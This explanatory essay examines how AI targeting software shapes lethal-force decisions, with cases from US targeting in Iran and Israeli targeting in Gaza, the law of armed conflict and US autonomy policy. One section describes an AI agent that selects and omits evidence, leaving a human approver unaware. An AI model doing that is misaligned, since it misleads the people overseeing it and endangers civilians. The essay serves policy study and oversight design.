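# The order of human and machine decisions in lethal force: AI as recommender and as decider

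## What is decided in a strike, and who can decide it first

In military usage, targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching a weapon or another response to each. Staff do much of this ahead of time, on a planning cycle. Armed forces use a quicker procedure, called dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up too late for the plan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, the difference between the two is the time available and has little to do with whether the target moves, since planners can schedule an attack on a moving target if they learn of it early enough.

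Software now takes part in both procedures. A decision-support system analyses data and gives findings or recommendations to a person who decides. Some weapons select and attack a target themselves. A machine is a *recommender* if its output takes effect only when a person approves it, and a *decider* if its output takes effect without anyone approving that particular target. The same software can be either, depending on the procedure in which people use it.

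### One vehicle, four minutes

Suppose a surveillance drone is watching a country road. Software analyzing the video marks a flatbed truck as a mobile rocket launcher because of the long tubes on its bed. In four minutes the truck will pass under trees and out of view. An officer in an operations room has the authority to approve an attack. The tubes may be launch tubes or irrigation pipes, and there is a farmhouse beside the road.

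The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on joint targeting, divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff find the truck by detecting it and judging it worth a closer look. At this point they may also discard a detection, add it to the list of things nobody may attack, or pass it to the planners. They fix the truck by confirming its identity and exact location and estimating how long it will stay open to attack, which here is four minutes. Someone then has to track it by keeping it in view, because staff who lose a target will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

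Most of the decisions are made in the step that the doctrine calls "target". Staff check whether attacking the truck would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, which the military calls collateral damage, and choose a means of attack. Someone then approves or refuses the attack. If it is approved, the crew receives the order and carries it out, still checking for any change that might affect the decision. The last step is an initial estimate of what the attack did.

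These steps overlap in practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow staff to carry them out in parallel, and note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the first two almost at once and the next ones with a much shorter approval process. Striking the truck therefore involves deciding whether it deserves attention, whether it is a launcher, whether the risk to the farmhouse is acceptable, and whether the attack should go ahead. A machine can make any of these decisions while a person makes the rest.

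### Five orders

Under *advice first*, the officer receives the video and the software's nomination together. (A nomination is a target that a machine or an analyst puts forward for approval, and the approver is the officer who accepts or rejects it.) She decides last, after seeing the nomination and as much of the evidence as time allows, but whenever she looks at the tubes, she already knows how the software classified them.

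Under *judgment first*, she gets the video without the label and records her own view (launcher, not a launcher, can't tell). Only then does the nomination appear, and she may revise her view. She acts last here too, and by the end she has seen the same material, but she has formed an opinion unaided and there is a record of it. That opinion is hard to keep independent of the software, because if the software found the truck, she can guess from the video's arrival that something about it looked suspicious.

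With *separate judgments*, the officer and the machine each give an answer without seeing the other's, and a fixed rule combines the two. The rule might allow an attack only if both find a launcher. Nobody acts last in the ordinary sense, because the rule determines the outcome, and although the officer has seen the video, the rule's author has never seen the truck. If one positive answer were enough, the machine could launch an attack over the officer's objection, and it would then be a decider.

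In a *veto arrangement*, the software gives notice that it will attack in, say, sixty seconds unless someone stops it. The officer has the last chance to act. If she had nothing else to do, she has seen the nomination and some of the video by then, but if she was dealing with another alert, she may have seen neither. The attack still goes ahead, because her silence counts as consent.

In *advance authorization*, the human decides first and the machine acts last. At six o'clock that morning, a commander authorizes attacks on rocket launchers of a certain type, along a certain stretch of road, until noon. At ten the software matches the truck to that type and attacks it. The commander was the last person to decide anything, and he had seen maps, intelligence reports and a description of the target type, but not the truck, its load, or who was standing outside the farmhouse at ten.

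### What each order does to the human decision

People still make decisions when the machine is a decider, whether under a veto or an advance authorization. The commander decided at six o'clock that anything matching the description in that place before noon should be attacked, and so gave up the chance to decide about this particular truck. He also decided about civilian harm, either by judging the whole stretch of road in advance or by accepting whatever estimate the software would produce at the time.

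Deciding early about a class of targets is an old practice. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), retired US Air Force officer Dean Korsak gives the example of the landmine, which cannot tell friend from foe once it is in the ground and is hard to recall. The soldiers who lay it decide in advance about everyone who will later step there. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) traces a more gradual development from the mechanical bombsights of the Second World War through laser and satellite guidance to target-recognition software, with which operators define a set of targets and the area in which the weapon may attack them. Even where no machine chooses anything, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance for time-sensitive targets.

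People and software can decide different parts of the same strike, as a recent attack appears to show. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation reported by Outlook India (2026), human operators directed the drone to the station, and software on board then selected the exact object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. This finding is based on recovered wreckage and the judgment of Ukrainian officials and outside specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

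A recommender raises the opposite worry, that software will shape the decision before a human makes it. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the process of identifying and striking targets, and AI that controls it. That distinction is too coarse for the truck example, though it is a sensible rule about who holds authority. When the advice comes first, the software has already picked one vehicle out of the morning's traffic, labelled it and proposed what to do about it. The officer answers yes or no to a question she did not frame, and she never sees the vehicles the software passed over.

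The effect grows with volume. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI in the 2026 fighting against Iran to send munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, or which steps the AI performed. But it does indicate roughly how many nominations a staff may have to handle.

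### Loops, levels and stages

Soldiers and policymakers usually describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop". A person *in the loop* must approve each attack, while a person *on the loop* supervises and can intervene. With people *out of the loop*, the machine completes the attack without human approval or supervision. Advice first, judgment first and separate judgments (under the rule that both must agree) all put the officer in the loop, and a veto puts her on it. Advance authorization leaves people out of the loop unless someone is still watching and can call off the attack. As Outlook India notes, these are not agreed legal categories, and the real degree of control depends on the system's design, how people deploy it and whether an operator can step in before the attack.

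Kahn goes further and argues that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security, because placing a person in front of a machine does not remove the risk. She also gives an example in which it is safer for the human to stay out. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, an F/A-18 pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to try to stay out of the loop but watch closely, and they are still responsible for the aircraft. The comparison is limited because a catapult launch has a single correct outcome, known beforehand, while the difficulty with the truck is finding out what the correct outcome is.

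Engineers have finer scales. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from the person doing the work to the computer doing everything without having to report it. Two of the orders are in the middle. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person stops it in time. Advance authorization belongs somewhere above level six. The scale became far more influential than Sheridan and Verplank intended, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

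One difficulty with a single ladder is that giving the machine a larger role has to mean giving the person a smaller one. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the truck case under advice first, the machine does nearly all of the gathering and analysing and proposes an action, and people approve it and fire. This description is much more accurate than "in the loop", and it shows how much of the work a machine can do even when it only recommends.

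Even so, the stages don't distinguish the first two orders, advice first and judgment first. In both, the same software does the same amount of work at every stage, and the same officer approves at the end. They differ only in whether she looked at the tubes before or after she read the word "launcher". Separate judgments don't fit the stages either, because the person and the machine both do the full analysis. None of these schemes records what the approver had seen when she approved, how long she had, or what somebody else had decided at six in the morning.

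### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

*Automation bias* is following a machine's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary readings on other instruments. In one of her experiments, students on a simulated flight knew that their gauges were always accurate and that their automated aid could be wrong. Six times the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and on average the students followed about four of the six. The officer makes a commission error if she can see couplings on the ends of the pipes and approves the attack anyway.

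The opposite failing, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's output because a machine produced it, even when the output is right. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Algorithm Aversion* studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical formula. People who had seen the formula make mistakes tended to prefer the human, even when they had also seen the formula do better overall, because they lose confidence in a formula faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. If the software mistook a tractor for a launcher last week, an officer who remembers that mistake may dismiss today's nomination of a real launcher.

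Nobody can tell from an approval rate alone whether officers are exercising judgment. An officer may approve every recommendation because the software is good, or reject half of them out of a dislike of computers. Telling officers to trust the machine less would lead them to approve fewer bad recommendations but also to reject more good ones.

### Three yardsticks

Any comparison of the five orders has to consider *speed*, the time from detection to a decision that can take effect, relative to how long the target will remain open to attack. If the target is open to attack for four minutes, one order may be fast enough and another too slow.

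It also has to look at the *handling of information*, meaning how much of the evidence bears on the decision and in what form. Machines can process more information than people can. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. People may still have knowledge that the software lacks, such as which month farmers in a particular valley lay their pipes.

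The remaining yardstick is the *ability to contest* an output, which means being able to question it on evidence and to change or stop what follows from it. An officer who thinks she is looking at irrigation pipes needs to know what led the software to report a launcher, and needs the attack to wait while she finds out. Under the advance authorization, the commander could have objected at six o'clock to the description of the target type or the choice of road, but not to the identification of this truck, which the software did not make until ten.

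## Mapping a targeting process to find where the machine has already decided

Many smaller decisions shape a nomination before it reaches an approver. For example, people chose which area the drone would observe and which kinds of object the software would mark. A legal adviser or evaluator who wants to know how much of a strike the approver decides has to list all of these decisions.

### Five questions for every decision

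An analyst mapping the process starts at the sensor and follows one target through to the strike. The analyst notes each point where a person or a program drops, labels, ranks or forwards something, and includes settings that somebody fixed weeks earlier. A point counts as a decision if a different result there would have changed what the next person received, even if nobody in the operations room thinks of it as one. The analyst then records five things about each decision.

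1. *Who frames the options.* With the truck on the country road, the software did. An engineer had earlier chosen its categories, and if "irrigation pipes" was never one of them, the software cannot report irrigation pipes.
2. *Who can change them.* Count only people who can do so from their own post while the target is still open to attack. The engineer could add a category next month, which is no help with this truck.
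3. *What that person sees.* Write down what appears on the screen (a label, a score, eight seconds of video) and leave out whatever else the system has stored.
4. *How long they have.* Measure from the moment the item reaches them to the moment they must answer, and subtract the time they spend on other items.
5. *The last moment at which anyone can reverse the decision.* An approval usually stays reversible until the weapon leaves the aircraft. If the software discards a real launcher, the last chance to correct it comes when the truck drives under the trees, and nobody notices it pass.

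The next step is to read across each row. If software frames the options, and nobody who could change them sees enough in time to know that they should, the software has made that decision. A later approval doesn't undo it. The same program can recommend the strike as a whole and decide which trucks anyone considers.

### The threshold, the ranking and the cases nobody sees

The first rows of such a map often look technical, and commanders tend to leave them to engineers. Detection software typically scores each object on how well it matches a category. Somebody sets a threshold, and only objects that score above it go on the list.

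An invented example shows how much that number matters. Ten thousand vehicles cross a sector in a day, and 100 of them are rocket launchers. The staff who check the list have ten working hours in total.

| Threshold | Launchers listed | Other vehicles listed | Length of list | Launchers as share of list | Launchers never shown | Time per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% | 40 | 6 minutes |
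| 0.7 | 80 | 320 | 400 | 20% | 20 | 90 seconds |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1,905 | 2,000 | about 5% | 5 | 18 seconds |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 finds twenty more launchers and puts 280 more ordinary vehicles on the list. At 0.7 the software wrongly marks only about 3% of ordinary vehicles (320 of 9,900), but because they outnumber launchers by 99 to one, these errors make up four-fifths of what the approver sees. She also has a quarter of the time she had at 0.9 for each entry. If she habitually approved nearly everything, and this worked tolerably at 0.9, it would be disastrous at 0.7, and she might not have been told that the threshold had changed.

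Choosing between these rows means choosing how many ordinary vehicles to expose to attack for each extra launcher found. That decision belongs to a commander, but if a programmer leaves the setting at its default, the programmer has made it.

When the list is longer than the staff can read, the ranking determines which entries they see. Suppose they read only the first 100. If the software sorts by score, those 100 entries are the same at a threshold of 0.7 as at 0.9. If it sorts by military value, lowering the threshold can replace clear matches for lesser targets with doubtful matches for important ones, so the 100 entries they read may contain far more mistakes.

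The approver can strike out a wrong entry, but she has no way to add a launcher that the software left off the list because it scored 0.6. Evidence about a listed target can also go unseen. Before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, nobody saw an analyst's 2019 note of changes at the site, according to The Decoder.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main software for finding targets and managing strikes on them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone video. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that it was unclear exactly how, and how far, US forces were using Maven in Iran. More has come out since, but anyone mapping the targeting process from public sources still has to combine accounts of the war with product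 descriptions and older exercises.

Maven's computer-vision models search satellite and drone feeds for objects they can label, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Much of the imagery therefore goes unreviewed by people, who in practice will not find an object that the models miss.

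The clearest account of what happens to a detection next is the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written in 2023 by Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in that Army corps. He writes that detections appeared on the whole staff's screens at once. Analysts accepted or rejected them, and developers used the answers to improve the models. The staff then vetted the detections against three documents that the commander had approved beforehand: a list of the kinds of target most worth attacking, standards that a detection had to meet before it counted as a target, and guidance on how to attack each kind. Detections that passed went into a queue in order of priority and then to the software that directs artillery or aircraft.

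Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the system also picked out the unit best placed to strike and drew up a plan of attack, including munitions. In CSIS's description of that step, the user sees a ranked set of aircraft or other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

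People in the chain of command give approval at the end of the process, after Maven sends them the request, as Probasco (2024) found in *Building the Tech Coalition*, her study of the corps's exercises. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a statement made in March by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that their software can send an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. According to the company, each military can decide how far to automate, within legal bounds, Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. Her report concerns trials and demonstrations, and it doesn't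 establish that US forces used this link in Iran.

Put together, these accounts give roughly the following map. The entries on reversal are inferences from the order of the steps.

| Decision | Who frames the options | Who can change them | What that person sees | Last chance to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Vision models and whoever chose their categories | Analysts, for objects the models marked | A labelled box, with other sources on the same map | When the object moves on |
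| Vetting | The commander, in standing lists and standards | The commander, beforehand | The detection and the standards | Approval |
| Ranking | Software, by criteria that users pick | Users who ask for a different list | A ranked list | When staff run out of time for the lower entries |
| Choice of weapon | A ranking algorithm | The user | Time, distance, fuel | The strike order |
| Approval | All of the above | The authorized commander | The request and whatever staff attach to it | Weapon release |

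The table has no column for time because the public accounts give no figures for it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that reviewers' time windows were "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without losing analytical rigor, but its evidence measures output and staffing. Testing that claim would require knowing how often reviewers caught mistakes. Somebody inside the process could fill in the missing column in a day, and should do so before relying on the rest of the table.

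Cooper's statement may be accurate about the last row, but it leaves open who decides in the others. The machine most clearly decides at detection, because analysts can reject a box it draws but aren't prompted to look where it drew none. Who decides in the ranking row is less clear. "Strategic importance" has to come from some set of weights, and no public account gives them or names the person who chose them.

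Mapping the process can also show that people framed more of the decision than headlines suggest. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes thousands of people who build target lists ahead of possible wars. On the first day of the Iran war, the software may often have been ranking options that people had framed years earlier.

It is also unclear what Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven, contributed. Earlier reports, which The Decoder repeats, credited it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) describes it as an additional reasoning layer. However, Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) calls one widely read description of Claude's role inaccurate, and Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, denies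 that language models had anything to do with the targeting of the school. A map of the targeting process should therefore mark Claude's role as uncertain. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that what such software did in a particular use of force is difficult to establish without privileged access.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military used two well-known AI targeting systems in Gaza. Gospel helped produce profiles of fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helped produce profiles of people, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona institute for Mediterranean studies. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes the approval chain for Gospel. The system recommended a target, an intelligence analyst reviewed the recommendation and decided whether to pass it along, and the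 targeting division could then send the target to the air force, the navy or ground commanders, who received it through an app on their phones.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender began with an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call in April 2024. In *‘Lavender’*, the version republished by Jews for Justice for Palestinians, his sources say the system marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. It marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

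At least three thresholds stood between that list and a strike, and people had set all of them before an analyst saw a name on the screen. Commanders decided what level of confidence to accept that a marked person was a fighter, which fighters the air force could kill at home, and how many civilian deaths they would accept in the process. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that officials significantly relaxed the second threshold and raised the third.

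The analyst may also have been given estimates without being able to see their weaknesses. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Israeli tools that use mobile-phone signals to estimate how many civilians remain in an area. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and people whose phones are dead don't register, so a commander could conclude that a full neighbourhood was nearly empty. Software that filtered intercepted conversations had trouble with slang. According to The Jerusalem Post, one person familiar with it complained to the Washington Post about the prospect of hearing "every watermelon in Gaza". Entries like these belong under "what that person sees", with a note of what the figure on the screen depends on.

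### The dispute over twenty seconds

Abraham's best-known finding is how little review Lavender's choices received. According to the passage excerpted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and didn't require them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he spent about twenty seconds on each target, enough to make sure it was a man. Common Dreams quotes another source who also spoke of "just a few seconds".

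The Israeli military rejects this picture. Its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the definitions in international law, according to the statement that The Conversation quotes. An intelligence official said in the Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation from the military's data-processing systems. The military told the Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. But The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target.

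These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes what analysts must do, while Abraham's sources describe what some of them did during a few weeks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two versions partly consistent and asks whether a second line of analysts vetted a target after the machine's first look and before it reached the team that carried out the strike. If they did, a twenty-second glance might have been one check among several; otherwise, it was the whole review. A map of the process should include a row for this second vetting only if it took place.

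Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) later wrote in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports of operators having only seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote to a study of another subject, and they rely on the Post investigation, which Ynet notes drew on internal documents and more than a dozen interviews, most of them anonymous. This is good reason to stop citing twenty seconds as the army's standard procedure, but it doesn't establish how long reviews took, and nobody has published an audit that does.

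The two explanations are connected. A commander who accepts lower confidence gets a longer list with more errors, and unless he also finds more reviewers, each name gets less time. In the invented example above, the eighteen-second review resulted from a threshold of 0.5 and ten hours of labour, without anyone ordering it.

What the reviewer checks matters as much as how long he takes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats +972's report that Lavender misidentified one person in ten. If that rate held for all 37,000 people the system marked, it wrongly marked some 3,700. Checking only that each target is male would remove the women among them but leave every man the software had mistaken for a fighter.

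### When an agent chooses the sources

So far, people have been able, at least in principle, to list the machine's decisions in advance, because engineers fix the categories, data feeds and threshold, and the software applies them until someone changes them. Agents built on language models work differently. A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. An agent combines a language model with memory, tools such as database searches, and a control program that lets it plan a task and act on the plan.

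Suppose the officer with four minutes asks an agent whether the truck is a launcher. The agent retrieves yesterday's satellite image, finds an intercepted call about a delivery, compares the truck's route with known depots, and stops searching. It writes that the truck left a suspected depot at dawn, that its tubes match a known launcher, and that a call suggests a weapons delivery. The officer doesn't learn that half of the call was unintelligible, or that the agent never searched last spring's images, which show the same truck bringing pipes to the same valley.

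The map should include each of those steps: which sources to query, when to stop, how to resolve conflicts between sources, what to leave out of the summary, and when to ask a person. The agent makes these choices anew for every question and may make them differently each time.

Maven already has tools of this general kind. CSIS lists one that gives users interactive assistants with access to their organization's data. It also says Palantir has demonstrated an agent that recommends next steps based on detections from drone sensors. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that Maven can sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or courses of action, and that military software lets non-programmers build agents for routine tasks. None of these accounts shows an agent choosing the evidence for a particular strike on Iran.

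In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that such agents threaten human judgment however many approvals remain. She points to four features that make agents useful for combining intelligence: they take initiative, interpret messy and conflicting data, break a broad goal into smaller ones, and draw on memory of earlier cases. Each feature moves a choice about what matters, or what to believe, from a person to the machine. She compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but withholds the video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings the charge in good faith, but the officer has determined the result.

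She considers three possible solutions and rejects them. Engineers exercise judgment when they design and test an agent, but what it does in the field depends too much on its own reasoning at the time for their intentions to explain the outcome. Supervisors can't follow a system working through thousands of data streams, so they would need another AI to do it, and the same question arises about that one. The person who gives final approval is judging evidence that the agent selected.

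That last point is too broad as stated, because commanders have always judged a selection that someone else made. Staff officers summarize, analysts leave things out, and a general who reads a two-page brief hasn't seen the intercepts. If that were enough to make an approval something other than a judgment, few commanders in history would have exercised any judgment. The old way of working also left little time for interpretation. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, telling an interviewer that his people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. An agent that did the collecting could leave analysts more time to judge. It can also log every search it made, whereas an analyst rarely writes down what he didn't look up. Stanley wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes.

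This reply shows that judgment is still possible, but not that it survives. Analysts get the extra time only if commanders don't use it for more targets, and the log helps only if someone reads it before the weapon leaves the aircraft. A human staff also has some protection because its members make different mistakes. One analyst may wonder about the pipes when another doesn't, but if every briefing comes from the same model, the same omission can recur in all of them. Feldstein makes a related point about Maven, which does so much of the integration in software that a design flaw can have outsized effects. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies current tasks can speed up such errors.

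Someone mapping a process that includes an agent can't list the agent's choices beforehand, but can write down which sources it must always query, which conflicts it must report, which facts it may not leave out of a summary, and who reads its log and how many minutes that person has. Davidovic recommends that some guardrails sit outside the language model, so that the model doesn't interpret its own restrictions. For the truck, one such rule might require the agent to search for earlier images of the same vehicle and to tell the officer if it found none or ran out of time to look.

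## What law and policy require a person to decide

The law of armed conflict sets out which targeting decisions must be made and places the duty to make them on people. The central text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that the main duties of precaution bind every state as customary law.

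### Precautions before and after the approval

Article 57 opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Its more specific duties arise at different points in a strike.

| Duty | Who has it | When it arises | For the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Those who plan or decide on the attack | From detection to approval | Find out whether the tubes are for rockets or water |
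| Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | Whoever chooses between targets | Ranking | Prefer a launcher parked in an empty field |
| Choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Choice of weapon | Use a smaller warhead, or wait until the truck has passed the farmhouse |
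| Refrain from the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Approval | Weigh the people in the farmhouse against one launcher |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | The article names nobody, so in practice anyone able to stop it | From approval until nobody can stop or divert the weapon | Stop if a closer view shows pipe couplings |

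Attackers must also warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it, as they usually do when the target is about to disappear under trees. States commonly read "feasible" as practically possible given the circumstances, including military ones, so a shorter check can be acceptable when attackers have four minutes rather than four hours.

The officer can't perform all these duties by approving the strike. If the software has shown her only one truck, she can't compare it with a launcher in an empty field, and whoever ranked the targets has already made that choice. She also can't know, when she approves, that a family will step out of the farmhouse thirty seconds later. Somebody has to keep watching after she approves the strike and have a way to stop it.

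The law doesn't require a different person for each duty, so one officer could carry out several if she had the time and the evidence. According to Outlook India, Israel says that its analysts identify targets, authorized officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Either arrangement can be lawful, but a legal adviser should be able to say who performs each duty in the table and when.

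This is hardest with advance authorization. At six in the morning the commander can judge the type of target, the road and the likely harm along it. The duty to cancel applies when a problem "becomes apparent", but at ten o'clock there may be nobody watching who could notice one. A better reading of the duty is that the commander must either keep someone watching or set limits so tight that the facts are unlikely to change before noon. On a narrow reading, the duty never arises if nobody is watching, but that would reward a commander for looking away and is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care.

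A veto arrangement gives a person a chance to cancel an attack, but may not give them time to weigh civilian harm. If an officer is busy with another alert and doesn't cancel a strike on a farmhouse, her silence can't count as an assessment of the harm to civilians there. Unless someone made that assessment earlier, the attack goes ahead without one.

Article 57 does not explicitly require a human to look at each target. The US Defense Department's law of war manual holds that the rules bind persons, who may use a weapon's automatic functions to help them comply. On this view, software may do some of the verifying, but the person using it still has the duty to verify and must have good grounds for relying on it.

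### The reasonable commander and the machine's advice

Lawyers judge those grounds by the standard of the reasonable commander. The usual test is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated it in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Information that emerges after the decision doesn't count. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, judged that Soviet troops were about to follow him.

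For a commander using a decision-support system, the machine's label is one item of information, and its value depends on how often such labels are right. In the invented example of the 10,000 vehicles, at a threshold of 0.7, four out of five entries on the list were ordinary vehicles. No reasonable commander who knew that would approve a strike on the label alone. At 0.9, two in five were still wrong, which is also far too many. The label might justify a closer look, but if video showed the truck firing a rocket, the label would hardly matter.

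If nobody told the officer that the threshold had dropped from 0.9 to 0.7, she may have relied on the list too much through no fault of her own. In that case, the harder questions are for the commander who changed the setting and the staff who didn't tell her. An investigation that examines only the approver could miss their role.

Commanders also have a weaker claim to be excused by time pressure if they created it. The staff aren't responsible for the trees that will hide the truck, but they may well have chosen the threshold that gave a handful of reviewers 2,000 entries to check.

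The standard can also count against a commander who ignores the machine. If the software has a good record of spotting civilians near a target and reports some at the farmhouse, he needs a reason to disregard that report. Algorithm aversion, like automation bias, can therefore be a legal failing.

The law has not settled which information counts as "available". An army may hold an old report that a building has become a school, but the person approving the strike may never see it. The approver may then have acted reasonably, even though the armed force may not have done everything feasible to verify the target. There is also little case law on machine advice. The test is what a commander ought to do, so a twenty-second review could fail it even if commanders come to treat that as normal because everyone around them does.

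### What US policy covers

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, sets policy specifically on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that operators can override, so it covers both veto arrangements and advance authorization. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Advice-first and judgment-first arrangements fall into this second category, as do separate judgments if the person and the machine must agree.

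Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with both kinds of weapon. The US government has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. A person need not approve each target, and can instead exercise judgment in deciding where, when, why and how to use the weapon. The commander at six o'clock may therefore have exercised enough judgment.

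The directive's procedural requirements are more definite. An autonomous weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or seek further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. Some are exempt, notably supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

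Critics point out that these requirements apply only to weapons. Software that only lists targets is not a weapon system, so the directive does not require senior review of it, however much it influences what people attack. The directive's description of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions such as finding possible targets, alerting an operator to them and ranking them. It covers those functions when they are part of a missile system, but apparently not when similar code runs on a headquarters server and sends its list to the same missile crew.

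The Pentagon could fairly answer that the law of war, the rules of engagement and its general principles for AI still apply to the server, and that requiring senior review of every program that sorts intelligence would include many spreadsheets. But those rules also apply to the missile, and the department still thought the missile needed a review. The review requirement could be extended more narrowly, to software whose output goes directly to someone with authority to approve strikes.

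There is no public sign that the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026, but its definitions are under discussion. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for an update instead, saying that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An adviser should check the current text before relying on any of these definitions.

In an AI strategy memo signed on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. He also gave officials 180 days to add a clause to AI contracts permitting "any lawful use". The memo did not change the directive, but it gave commanders a reason to interpret "appropriate" broadly.

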